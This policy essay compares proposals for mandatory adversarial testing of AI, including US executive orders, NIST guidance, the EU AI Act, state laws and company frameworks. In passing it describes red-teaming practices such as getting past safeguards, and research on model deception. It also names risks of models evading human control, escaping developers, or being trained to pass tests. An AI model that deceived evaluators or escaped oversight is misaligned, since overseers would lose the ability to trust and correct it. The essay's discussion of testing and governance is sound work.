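# Which AI systems should face adversarial testing, and whether robustness standards can contain it

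## What adversarial testing is, and what a rule about it has to settle

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking or misusing an AI model or system to find out how it fails. Developers of large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) do it before they release a product, and since 2023 governments have begun to write it into orders, statutes and technical standards. Governments have not agreed on who should have to do it. Some rules cover only the most capable general-purpose models. Others depend on what a system is used for, regardless of how capable it is. Still others include adversarial testing in ordinary quality standards, which treat hostile users as one more difficult operating condition.

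Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant. The model is the trained network that turns a customer's message into a reply. The system is everything the customer deals with, meaning the network plus the chat window, the login, the filters that block certain replies and the link to the account database. If the bank hires testers to try to get another customer's balance out of the assistant, that is adversarial testing. It becomes red-teaming when people or programs play the attacker and adapt, dropping what fails and building on what partly works. Running a fixed list of hostile messages overnight is adversarial testing but not red-teaming, because nothing in it adapts. The threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The attacker might be a fraudster who wants other people's account details and has an ordinary account, no inside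 knowledge and a weekend to spend on the attack. If the attacker were instead a former employee with a copy of the network, the test would be different.

Robustness and reliability are the older engineering terms. A robust system keeps performing as intended under disturbed, unusual or hostile conditions. The bank's assistant is robust if it still gives correct answers when a customer types badly, mixes two languages or tries to mislead it. EU law uses the word more narrowly, for unintended causes only, which would exclude attempts to mislead the assistant. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. The assistant is reliable if it answers balance queries correctly through a year of normal traffic. It could do that without being robust if nobody attacked it during the year.

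### Two kinds of test under one name

"Adversarial testing" refers to two activities with different aims. In one, the tester wants to know whether an attacker can make a system fail at its job. The standard example is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by what they show. Somebody alters a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice, and the classifier names the wrong object. The harm comes through whatever relied on the classifier, perhaps a car or a hospital scanner, and nobody thinks the classifier itself is dangerous. A good result is that the classifier gives the same answer as it did before the photograph was altered.

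In the other, the tester wants to know what harm a capable model could help its user do. The user is the attacker, the people harmed are third parties, and the danger comes from the model performing well. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a method called the uplift study. People use the model as an assistant on a task that stands in for the harmful one, and the testers check whether novices can now do things they couldn't do before, so a high score is cause for concern.

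The two kinds of test overlap when they target a model's safeguards. A company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets past the refusal has both made the system fail at its job and obtained the harmful help. The Institute's staff judged such safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle", so the overlap is substantial. Still, a system's result on one test doesn't establish its result on the other. A bank's fraud detector may perform very badly under attack and have nothing to offer someone trying to build a weapon, while a large model that never misreads a picture may give excellent help to someone planning a cyber attack. Some of the disagreement over scope probably comes from people picturing different tests. Those concerned about misuse look for the few models that know enough to be useful to a criminal, while those concerned about classifiers see weak points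 wherever people depend on a machine's decision.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings, and the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security adopted the practice, using a red team to emulate a realistic intruder so that defenders learn where they are weak. Wood and Duggan, whom the paper cites, gave a warning that matters for lawmakers, that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

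Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that machine learning researchers have worked on the problem in image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness, whereas a programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code. A tester can therefore find a fault that nobody knows how to repair, and a rule that assumes faults can be fixed once found will work badly for it.

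Language-model red-teaming is the newest branch of adversarial testing, and companies developed most of it themselves. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six publicly reported exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The goals ranged from finding national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early rounds to decide what to test next. Six cases found by searching public reports are a small sample, and the companies may do more in private, but the exercises vary enough to show that a law that simply requires "red-teaming" does not yet require anything specific.

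### The choices a requirement makes

Anyone drafting an adversarial testing requirement has to decide which systems must be tested, whether testers attack the model alone or the whole system, what kind of attacker they imitate, who does the testing, and what happens after a bad result. In practice, the company being tested will decide whatever the drafters leave open.

A rule can require testing based on what a system can do (capability-based scope), what it is used for (use-based scope), or some mixture of the two. Officials have to decide which systems to test before the full test can show which are dangerous, so drafters use proxies, such as the amount of computation used in training or a list of sensitive uses. Any proxy will include some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones.

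Sinha and colleagues argue firmly for testing the whole system rather than the model alone. Real attackers target the weakest component, whether that is the model or the software around it. Components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and a system with proper controls can be secure even if one part is not. Current practice still tests the two separately. Sinha and colleagues chart a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that security teams carry out on the rest of the software. The reverse was true of the cyber papers, none of which described an attack on an AI component. The choice between model and system also affects who is responsible for testing, because the developer holds the model, while a bank or hospital often holds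 the finished system.

A rule also has to settle what kind of attacker to test against. The U.S. AI Safety Institute divides a "threat profile" into the malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor could use the model, and how harm would follow. Companies have often been less specific. In the six exercises, broad targets were more common than specific ones. Feffer and colleagues explain that developers hoped a vague brief would produce more varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs came easily there. A precise brief has limits too. The Institute warns that an organisation may be unable to match a malicious actor's time, resources or niche expertise, and that fully realistic imitation can be dangerous or unethical in itself.

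The problems that testing finds depend partly on who does the attacking. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowdworkers or event visitors, and other language models. The crowds had limited time and the same kind of remote access as a paying developer, so risks that take patience to reach could go untested. Experts had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. Language models used as attackers usually needed full access to the target's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, which few outsiders get. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that the leading laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. That is a view about good practice, and it leaves open whether a law should require such testing, and of whom.

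When a test produces a bad result, a rule can require the developer to report it, to repair the fault and test again, or to hold the product back. Voluntary practice offers no settled pattern to copy. In half of the six exercises, the organisations published no specific examples of the risky behaviour they had found. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models, while in other exercises companies withheld the details as too sensitive. Without consequences for failure, a test is only record-keeping, but heavy consequences give the people running it a reason not to look too hard, which is close to the worry Wood and Duggan had about audits. Drafters cannot entirely avoid this tension.

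### Executive Order 14110 and the question of scope

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made scope a practical question for US agencies. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers taking part (Federal Register, 2023). Under this definition, the testing is most often done by dedicated red teams, which use adversarial methods to identify problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and potential risks from misuse.

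That definition covers both kinds of test and much else. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that testing need not concern security, or even use adversarial attacks, to count as red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues found the description "strikingly vague" because it leaves open which risks the exercise should catch, who besides the developers should take part, and how anyone should document and manage the findings. The order also defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware, application or tool that operates in whole or in part using AI, so on the definitions alone, red-teaming could apply to a spam filter as much as to GPT-4.

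The narrowing came through another definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was an AI model that

- is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (it learns from the data itself, without people labelling each item);
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can be put to use in many different settings; and
- exhibits, or could easily be modified to exhibit, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

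The order gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations; and permitting a model to evade human control through deception or obfuscation. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against those uses. So although the order defined red-teaming as something done to a system, this category depended on what the model could do without those safeguards.

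Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the federal government on an ongoing basis. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum to reach 10^26. The government set the threshold for biology a thousand times lower, an early acknowledgment that one computing threshold would not track danger in every field.

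The companies' reports had to include the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and describe any measures taken in response. Before that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-teaming they had already conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 required companies to report tests but did not itself order them to run any, and it set no pass mark or consequence for a bad result.

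The provision on guidance was wider. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable "developers of AI, especially of dual-use foundation models" to conduct red-teaming, with an exception for components of national security systems. The guidelines were therefore also meant for developers of other models. Section 10.1, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces in an archived copy, covered the government's own AI. It required the White House budget office to set minimum risk practices for federal uses that affect people's rights or safety, whatever the size of the model. The listed practices included assessing data quality, monitoring deployed systems and offering human review of adverse decisions, but not red-teaming. Red-teaming appeared further down, in recommendations to agencies on external testing,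 and only for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The order thus set its scope by computing power for one purpose and by the effect on people for another, while its guidance was addressed to more or less all developers.

NIST had to make this workable. In December NIST (2023) asked the public for information, with replies due by 2 February 2024. Its topics covered nearly every choice described above. It asked about the appropriate unit of analysis ("models, systems, deployments, etc."), how to identify threat models, what internal and external review red-teaming needs at each stage of a system's life, how to compose a red team, and whether small and large organisations alike could afford the exercise. It also asked about the limitations of red-teaming and what other practices could fill the gaps. *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial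 Intelligence*, a reply from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers six topics, starting with red-teaming.

NIST kept the two kinds of test separate in what it published. On 26 July 2024, it released both Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, and the first draft of its guidelines on misuse. Dioptra was for users and developers of AI systems generally, while the guidelines covered only dual-use foundation models. The second draft, published in January 2025, kept that limit, although NIST acknowledged in a footnote that many smaller, specialised models "can also be misused in harmful ways". The second draft also did not cover accidental harm.

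On 20 January 2025, five days after that draft came out, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the voluntary drafting continued for a while, and NIST (2025) accepted comments on the misuse guidelines until 15 March. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, returns to part of the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to use classified benchmarks of cyber capability to identify "covered frontier models", which developers may then volunteer for government review before release. Scope is again based on capability, with capability measured by benchmarks instead of inferred from training compute.

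There are three competing views on what a lasting rule should look like. Some people hold that only the most capable general-purpose models should face mandatory adversarial testing, because they are the ones that could help a user do large-scale harm. Others would extend it to all AI systems in proportion to their use, because an attack on even an ordinary system can hurt the people who depend on it. A third group would create no separate duty and instead make adversarial testing one of several methods within the robustness and reliability standards that products have to meet anyway.

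## The case for testing only the most capable general-purpose models

Supporters of a narrow testing duty start from the worst outcomes, so they want lawmakers to require adversarial testing only for models capable enough to help somebody do harm on a very large scale. Other AI systems would be left to the rules that already govern their use. Three replies to NIST's request for information contain most of the reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, submitted *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates advanced models, submitted a comment. GovAI, a research centre, published the third, *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, whose writers note that they do not speak for the centre.

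Apollo and GovAI wrote only about dual-use foundation models, in Apollo's case because it specialises in them. Their choice of subject doesn't imply that all other systems should be exempt, so an exemption needs its own justification.

### Severe harms, shared faults and scarce testers

When an ordinary AI system fails, the damage is mostly limited to the task it performs. If fraudsters defeat a bank's fraud detector, for example, the bank and its customers lose money. The harm from a model that gives a novice working help with a biological weapon has no such limit. Apollo Research wrote that consequences this severe call for "very high confidence" in evaluation methods, a higher standard than anyone would apply to tests of a spam filter.

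In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access to Mythos, a model that could far outpace humans at finding and exploiting new software vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). This supports the case for narrow testing, because the ability appeared first in a leading general-purpose model. It is weaker evidence about where the ability will be in two years. Cheaper models may catch up, and a testing threshold that rises with the frontier would then miss them.

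Apollo adds a reason that concerns how well the risks are known more than how severe they are. The makers of a fraud detector know what it is for and can list most of the ways it might go wrong. Nobody has such a list for a large general-purpose model, because people discover its abilities only as they try new requests or connect new tools. Apollo therefore doubted that quality management and similar methods, which deal with risks somebody has already identified, would be thorough enough. If that is right, adversarial testing matters most for general-purpose models because it looks for unidentified risks, and these models have more of them. The argument is also a direct objection to folding such testing into ordinary product standards.

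If the bank, a hospital and a school all build assistants on the same model, all three may inherit any weakness in its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute argued that the developer is best placed to find such a weakness because it knows how it trained the model and what safeguards it added, and it often withholds that information from customers for security or commercial reasons. One repair by the developer can also reach every product, provided the fault is in the model and not in what the bank has built around it.

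Skilled testing takes a lot of work, as Apollo's account of its own procedure shows. The testers begin by defining the behaviour they are looking for and how it could lead to harm, and ask outside experts to criticise the definition. They build varied scenarios that have only that behaviour in common, so that they don't measure something that merely accompanies it. Then they repeat the experiments with different wording, because a small change in a prompt can have a surprisingly large effect on a language model's answer. Finally, they look for other explanations of the result.

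In a study of deception, for example, Apollo's researchers gave a model a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before acting. They realised that the scratchpad might itself be prompting the model to play a deceptive character, so they reran the experiment with and without it and revised their interpretation. They later ran a further variation in response to comments from other researchers. All this work tested only one kind of behaviour. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would also require specialists in biology, since testers without them may run the wrong experiments or misread the results.

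If a law required work of that quality for every customer-service chatbot, there would not be enough people to do it, and companies would probably comply with much less thorough testing. Apollo, however, gives no count of qualified testers and expects independent testing to increase their number. A shortage of testers is a good reason to start with the most dangerous models, but a weaker reason to limit testing to them permanently.

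The access testers need is another reason to test only the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute wants outside testers to have the exact model the company intends to release, along with details of its safeguards and the results of internal tests. Apollo adds that testers sometimes need a version without safeguards, since otherwise they can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or has refused. A developer has to protect such a version from theft, and the Institute suggests on-site testing and confidentiality agreements. Arranging this with a few companies is feasible, but arranging it with every firm that adapts a model would give many more people copies of the most sensitive material.

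The final reason to test only the most capable models is cost. According to the Institute, the heaviest work should fall on the "handful of major companies" that build advanced systems, because deployers are more numerous and often short of resources. Supervising a few developers is also easier than supervising everyone who uses their products. The Institute still proposed liability for everyone in the chain, including deployers, within their own sphere. It would also treat a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass as a defective product.

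### How narrow the view really is

In its reply, the Institute proposed a change to Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model that fits poorly with a rule for large models alone. A model had to meet every condition in the definition, the last of which was high performance at dangerous tasks. The Institute wanted to replace the last "and" with "or". A large, broadly trained model would then count even if nobody had yet seen it do anything dangerous because, the Institute argued, such models can have abilities that nobody anticipates. A small specialised model would also count if it performed well at a dangerous task. On the Institute's reasoning, a model's danger justifies the duty, and its size and generality only help regulators guess whether it is dangerous.

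Apollo still focuses on the most capable models when deciding who should be tested, but it wants testers to examine the AI system with every tool and opportunity it could realistically acquire, such as web search, rather than the model alone. It also wants them to consider how many people can use the system. Apollo asked NIST to sort models by risk so that standards would not burden low-risk ones.

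The replies also differ on whether testing should be compulsory. GovAI's reply says that developers "should be encouraged" to evaluate and red-team their models throughout development, decide in advance which results would indicate an unacceptable risk, and submit to outside scrutiny. Apollo would begin with voluntary international standards and review them regularly. The Future of Life Institute goes furthest and would require external red-teaming, ideally by the government itself.

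### Who holds the view in 2026

By 2026 the companies that would have to do the testing were asking for versions of the requirement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, following a framework it published in June. Under that framework, the rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Those developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

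The framework's money thresholds take the argument about burden to its conclusion by requiring testing only from companies that can afford it. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would therefore be exempt from testing.

The draft limits what the government could do after a bad test result. It could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed has caused damage on that scale, but the draft covers foreseeable harm, so the government could seek to block a model before anyone was hurt.

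OpenAI has much the same concern. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, argues that the most capable systems deserve attention because they are beginning to show abilities in cyber offence and biological misuse, and because there are early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

Advocacy groups want a stricter version. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, asked for binding government-set standards and wrote that "Auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently." Brundage (2026) and many co-authors give a reason for independent auditing: outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The letter's signatories call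 their requests a minimum, say that further rules for children's use of chatbots deserve attention, and do not claim that only advanced models matter.

Rules based on capability can also apply to a model before it is released, an advantage that the letter brings out and the 2024 replies barely mention. The letter's signatories complain that companies have not been open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Because an unreleased model has no customers and, in the ordinary sense, no use, a rule that depends on use cannot yet apply to it.

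Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays an Axios report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

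Sacks's objection is weaker against a testing duty that exempts smaller competitors than against one that covers everyone. It is stronger against another part of Anthropic's draft, which would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories instead want a federal minimum that states may exceed.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, combines a narrow testing rule with wider protections. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm,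 and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met them. People affected by less powerful systems, such as those that help a health insurer decide whether to pay for treatment, would be able to challenge the decision and have a qualified person review it. This may be the most defensible form of the narrow view, because it recognizes that ordinary systems can also cause harm and gives the people affected a different remedy.

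None of this is federal law. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper called for strong third-party evaluation as Democrats prepared to take control of the Senate in January 2027. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, hoped for common ground on "catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks for the most advanced models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

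### The EU's duty to test

The European Union already has a compulsory rule of this kind. Article 51 of the AI Act creates the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and the law presumes that a model belongs to it once training has used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of Executive Order 14110's main reporting threshold, according to the figures in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The drafters used compute as a proxy for capability, but how well it tracks capability is disputed.

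Article 55(1)(a) places the testing duty on providers of models in that category, so a bank does not acquire the duty merely by building an assistant on somebody else's model. The provider has to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This requirement changes as the field advances, and it is demanding because the field is young. In 2024, Apollo was still urging NIST to standardise what counts as an evaluation.

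The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which the provider must carry out and document, leaving a record for the regulator to examine. The aim is to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come from the most capable models. This clause is not about smaller faults, such as one that lets a tester trick the bank's assistant into misquoting one customer's balance.

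The clause doesn't require an outside tester or set a score that a model must reach, though a reader might expect both.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show compliance, supplies some of the missing detail. It calls for evaluators with suitable expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model to find out what it can really do. It also calls for providers to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

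Providers record much of this in written frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also has sections on model reports and input from outside experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins by identifying capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks.

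Such a document can include every expected section without protecting anyone. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and partly on California's SB 53. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with the rules and said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Whether the European duty improves on that depends on how closely the regulator examines the underlying tests.

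### Voluntary tests in Washington

The US federal government has taken the same approach to scope but made its review voluntary. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the review under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a framework, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber security agency doing much of the work. A developer submits a model, and a classified benchmark measures its capability in cyber operations. If the director of the NSA then designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

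An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Sacks, quoted by Federal News Network, called the reduction "a game changer" because labs could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release. He also said the framework was meant only for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for each new version of an existing model. The order forbids agencies from using the framework as a basis for mandatory clearance, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that the government cannot block a launch.

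President Trump had postponed the signing in May. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* attributes the delay to his worry that the order would hold back American companies competing with China. That worry is one reason the capability-based view appeals to people who dislike regulation, since a rule limited to the most capable models would slow very few releases.

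The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of what frontier models could do in an attack, which makes them tests of dangerous capability. They are strikingly narrow. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), those tests also cover biosecurity and chemical weapons.

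Apollo defines red-teaming as searching for a capability to prove that it exists, and benchmarking as estimating how often a model behaves in a certain way across a set range of inputs. A model with a modest benchmark score might still have an ability that a persistent attacker could draw out, so Apollo recommends using both.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the federal tests deal with this. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that these were still undisclosed. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plan told Politico it would apply only to top-tier products from US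 developers and exempt lower-cost software.

The Semafor column concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars, but defends the arrangement as a way to give the government an early look at what is coming. Some of the secrecy is defensible. Apollo argues that developers should not know red-teamers' methods, because they may otherwise train a model to pass the test without removing the danger. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to conceal which models the framework covers or what the government does when one does badly.

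On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It too is voluntary and has no legal force.

### State laws and pending proposals

California and New York have passed binding laws that require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. California's is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither prescribes a particular adversarial test, so how much red-teaming a company must do under these laws depends on what it promises in its plan. The table compares them with the European duty, the federal tests and the main proposals.

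| Measure | Trigger | Test | Tester | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Model evaluation that includes adversarial testing | The provider, with outside evaluators under the voluntary Code | Duty to reduce the risks found; fines for breach |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Whatever the developer's published plan commits it to | Whoever the plan provides for | Penalties for failing to publish or follow the plan |
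| Federal framework under Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Assessment of offensive cyber capability | Federal agencies | Early government access; no power to block release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models from developers above a revenue or spending threshold | Tests for serious risks | The developer, with review by registered outside evaluators | A court may halt a model in extreme cases |
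| Senator Cantwell's framework | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Audit against NIST standards | Independent auditors | No release until the audit confirms compliance |

Of the measures already in force, only the European one expressly requires adversarial testing. Californian officials have since suggested requiring more than a published plan. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying the Anadolu Agency, describes a state report of 16 November that recommends binding standards for major developers throughout a model's development. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their full findings. State officials could also order an immediate halt to a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The legislature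 would have to approve all of these proposals.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* observes that capability thresholds tell developers what to do as their models grow stronger but settle little about who may obtain those models. Every trigger in the table has this gap. Two models with identical test results could present quite different risks if one went to fifty vetted organisations and the other to anyone with a credit card. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds for a similar reason. It defines frontier AI by capability, in specialised as well as general-purpose fields, and treats the boundary as shifting with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. This definition is probably more accurate than a numerical threshold, but a company would find it much harder to know in advance whether the law applied.

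### Hazard levels in place of a single line

One answer to the problem of a single threshold is to have several. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US policy paper that circulated in November 2026, proposes a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It takes the idea from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Under biosafety levels, nobody has to decide whether a microbe is "dangerous" in general. A laboratory handling a mild bacterium needs gloves and a sink, while one handling Ebola needs sealed suits and its own air supply.

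NIST would draw up the AI scale with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan to implement them. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners do at large financial institutions, and would have full access to test whether the safeguards matched the risk.

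The proposal is attractive because it would let regulators match precautions to test results instead of choosing between a full set of duties and none. But the comparison with pathogens is weaker than it looks, because a biologist can usually identify a microbe and look up what it does, whereas an evaluator has to discover a model's abilities by testing and may miss some. A model's level can also rise after release if somebody connects it to new tools. The proposal leaves the hardest part of the job to the agencies, which must work out which measurements would place a model at each level.

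The paper also uses criteria other than capability for military and intelligence AI. AI used in high-risk missions would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before deployment, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. These requirements would apply because of the AI's purpose, whether or not it came from one of the most advanced models.

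## The case for testing all AI systems, in proportion to their use

People who want adversarial testing to cover more than the most capable models usually argue from how a system is used. They think the duty to test should depend on what the system does to people and who can access it, and that the model's size hardly matters. For example, a bank's credit-scoring classifier, which predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, may be small enough to run on a laptop. But it can wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people, and an applicant who learns how to fool it can take money that the bank never gets back.

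### Harm, exposure and ordinary software

Fairly simple programs have caused some of the best-documented harm from automated decisions. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. MiDAS would have fallen below any compute threshold for testing. Nobody had attacked it, so the case is better evidence for choosing systems by their use than for testing them adversarially. Checking the program against old claims would probably have been enough to reveal the errors.

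In its comments to NIST, CSET (2024) wanted officials to judge an error by how many people are exposed to it as well as by how severe the harm is. Otherwise, a long-running fault that does a little damage to a great many people would not usually count as serious. A testing rule aimed only at catastrophic misuse excludes such faults.

Attackers also have little reason to prefer the most capable model. Someone who wants money or personal records will attack whichever system holds them and is easy to reach. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, warns that rapid adoption of AI will leave government and industry with a broad "attack surface", meaning many points where an attacker could get in. This reasoning is reasonable, but it comes from general experience of computer security. Reliable counts of attacks on small or narrow AI systems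 are hard to find, so it is unclear how common they are.

Security testing of ordinary software has never depended on how advanced the software is. US federal agencies choose their safeguards from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, which includes red-team exercises that simulate attempts to compromise an organisation's systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites the catalogue as an example of the experience that AI testers have neglected. But NIST's baselines include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in with permission, only for systems where a breach would do severe damage, and leave full red-team exercises optional.

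The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, similarly requires them to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Banks that supervisors select must also undergo tests that imitate real attackers, normally every three years. The precedent from ordinary software supports testing requirements that increase with the stakes much more than it supports one test for everybody.

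The last argument is that developers can't fully know how their models will be used. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a US trade body with nearly 400 members, objected that NIST's first draft on misuse addressed only the developers of models. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) points out that customers may use a broadly applicable model in ways its developer never intended. The draft asked developers to measure the risk of misuse, but that risk depends heavily on who uses the model and how. The difficulty is greatest with open models, because other people can download and run them, so the developer has less control over their use.

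This partly answers the Future of Life Institute's claim that developers are best placed to find weaknesses, because only the bank knows which account records its assistant can open and how customers must prove who they are. CSET found a general lack of understanding of the risks of putting a foundation model inside a larger system and giving it privileges. For instance, a model with access to sensitive data might leak it in certain contexts. CSET therefore wanted red-teamers to test the model, the system, the interaction between user and machine, and the deployed application. It prioritized system and deployment faults, especially in possible government uses.

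Some risks can be assessed fairly well before anyone builds a product, while others appear only in a particular setting. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to separate the two, citing drug development as an example of predictable risk and chatbots as an example of risk that depends on context. If that division is right, a developer can do much of the assessment of predictable risks once for everyone, but someone has to examine a chatbot again wherever a company deploys it.

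### What the commenters asked for

None of the organisations that made these arguments asked for a law requiring adversarial testing of every AI system.

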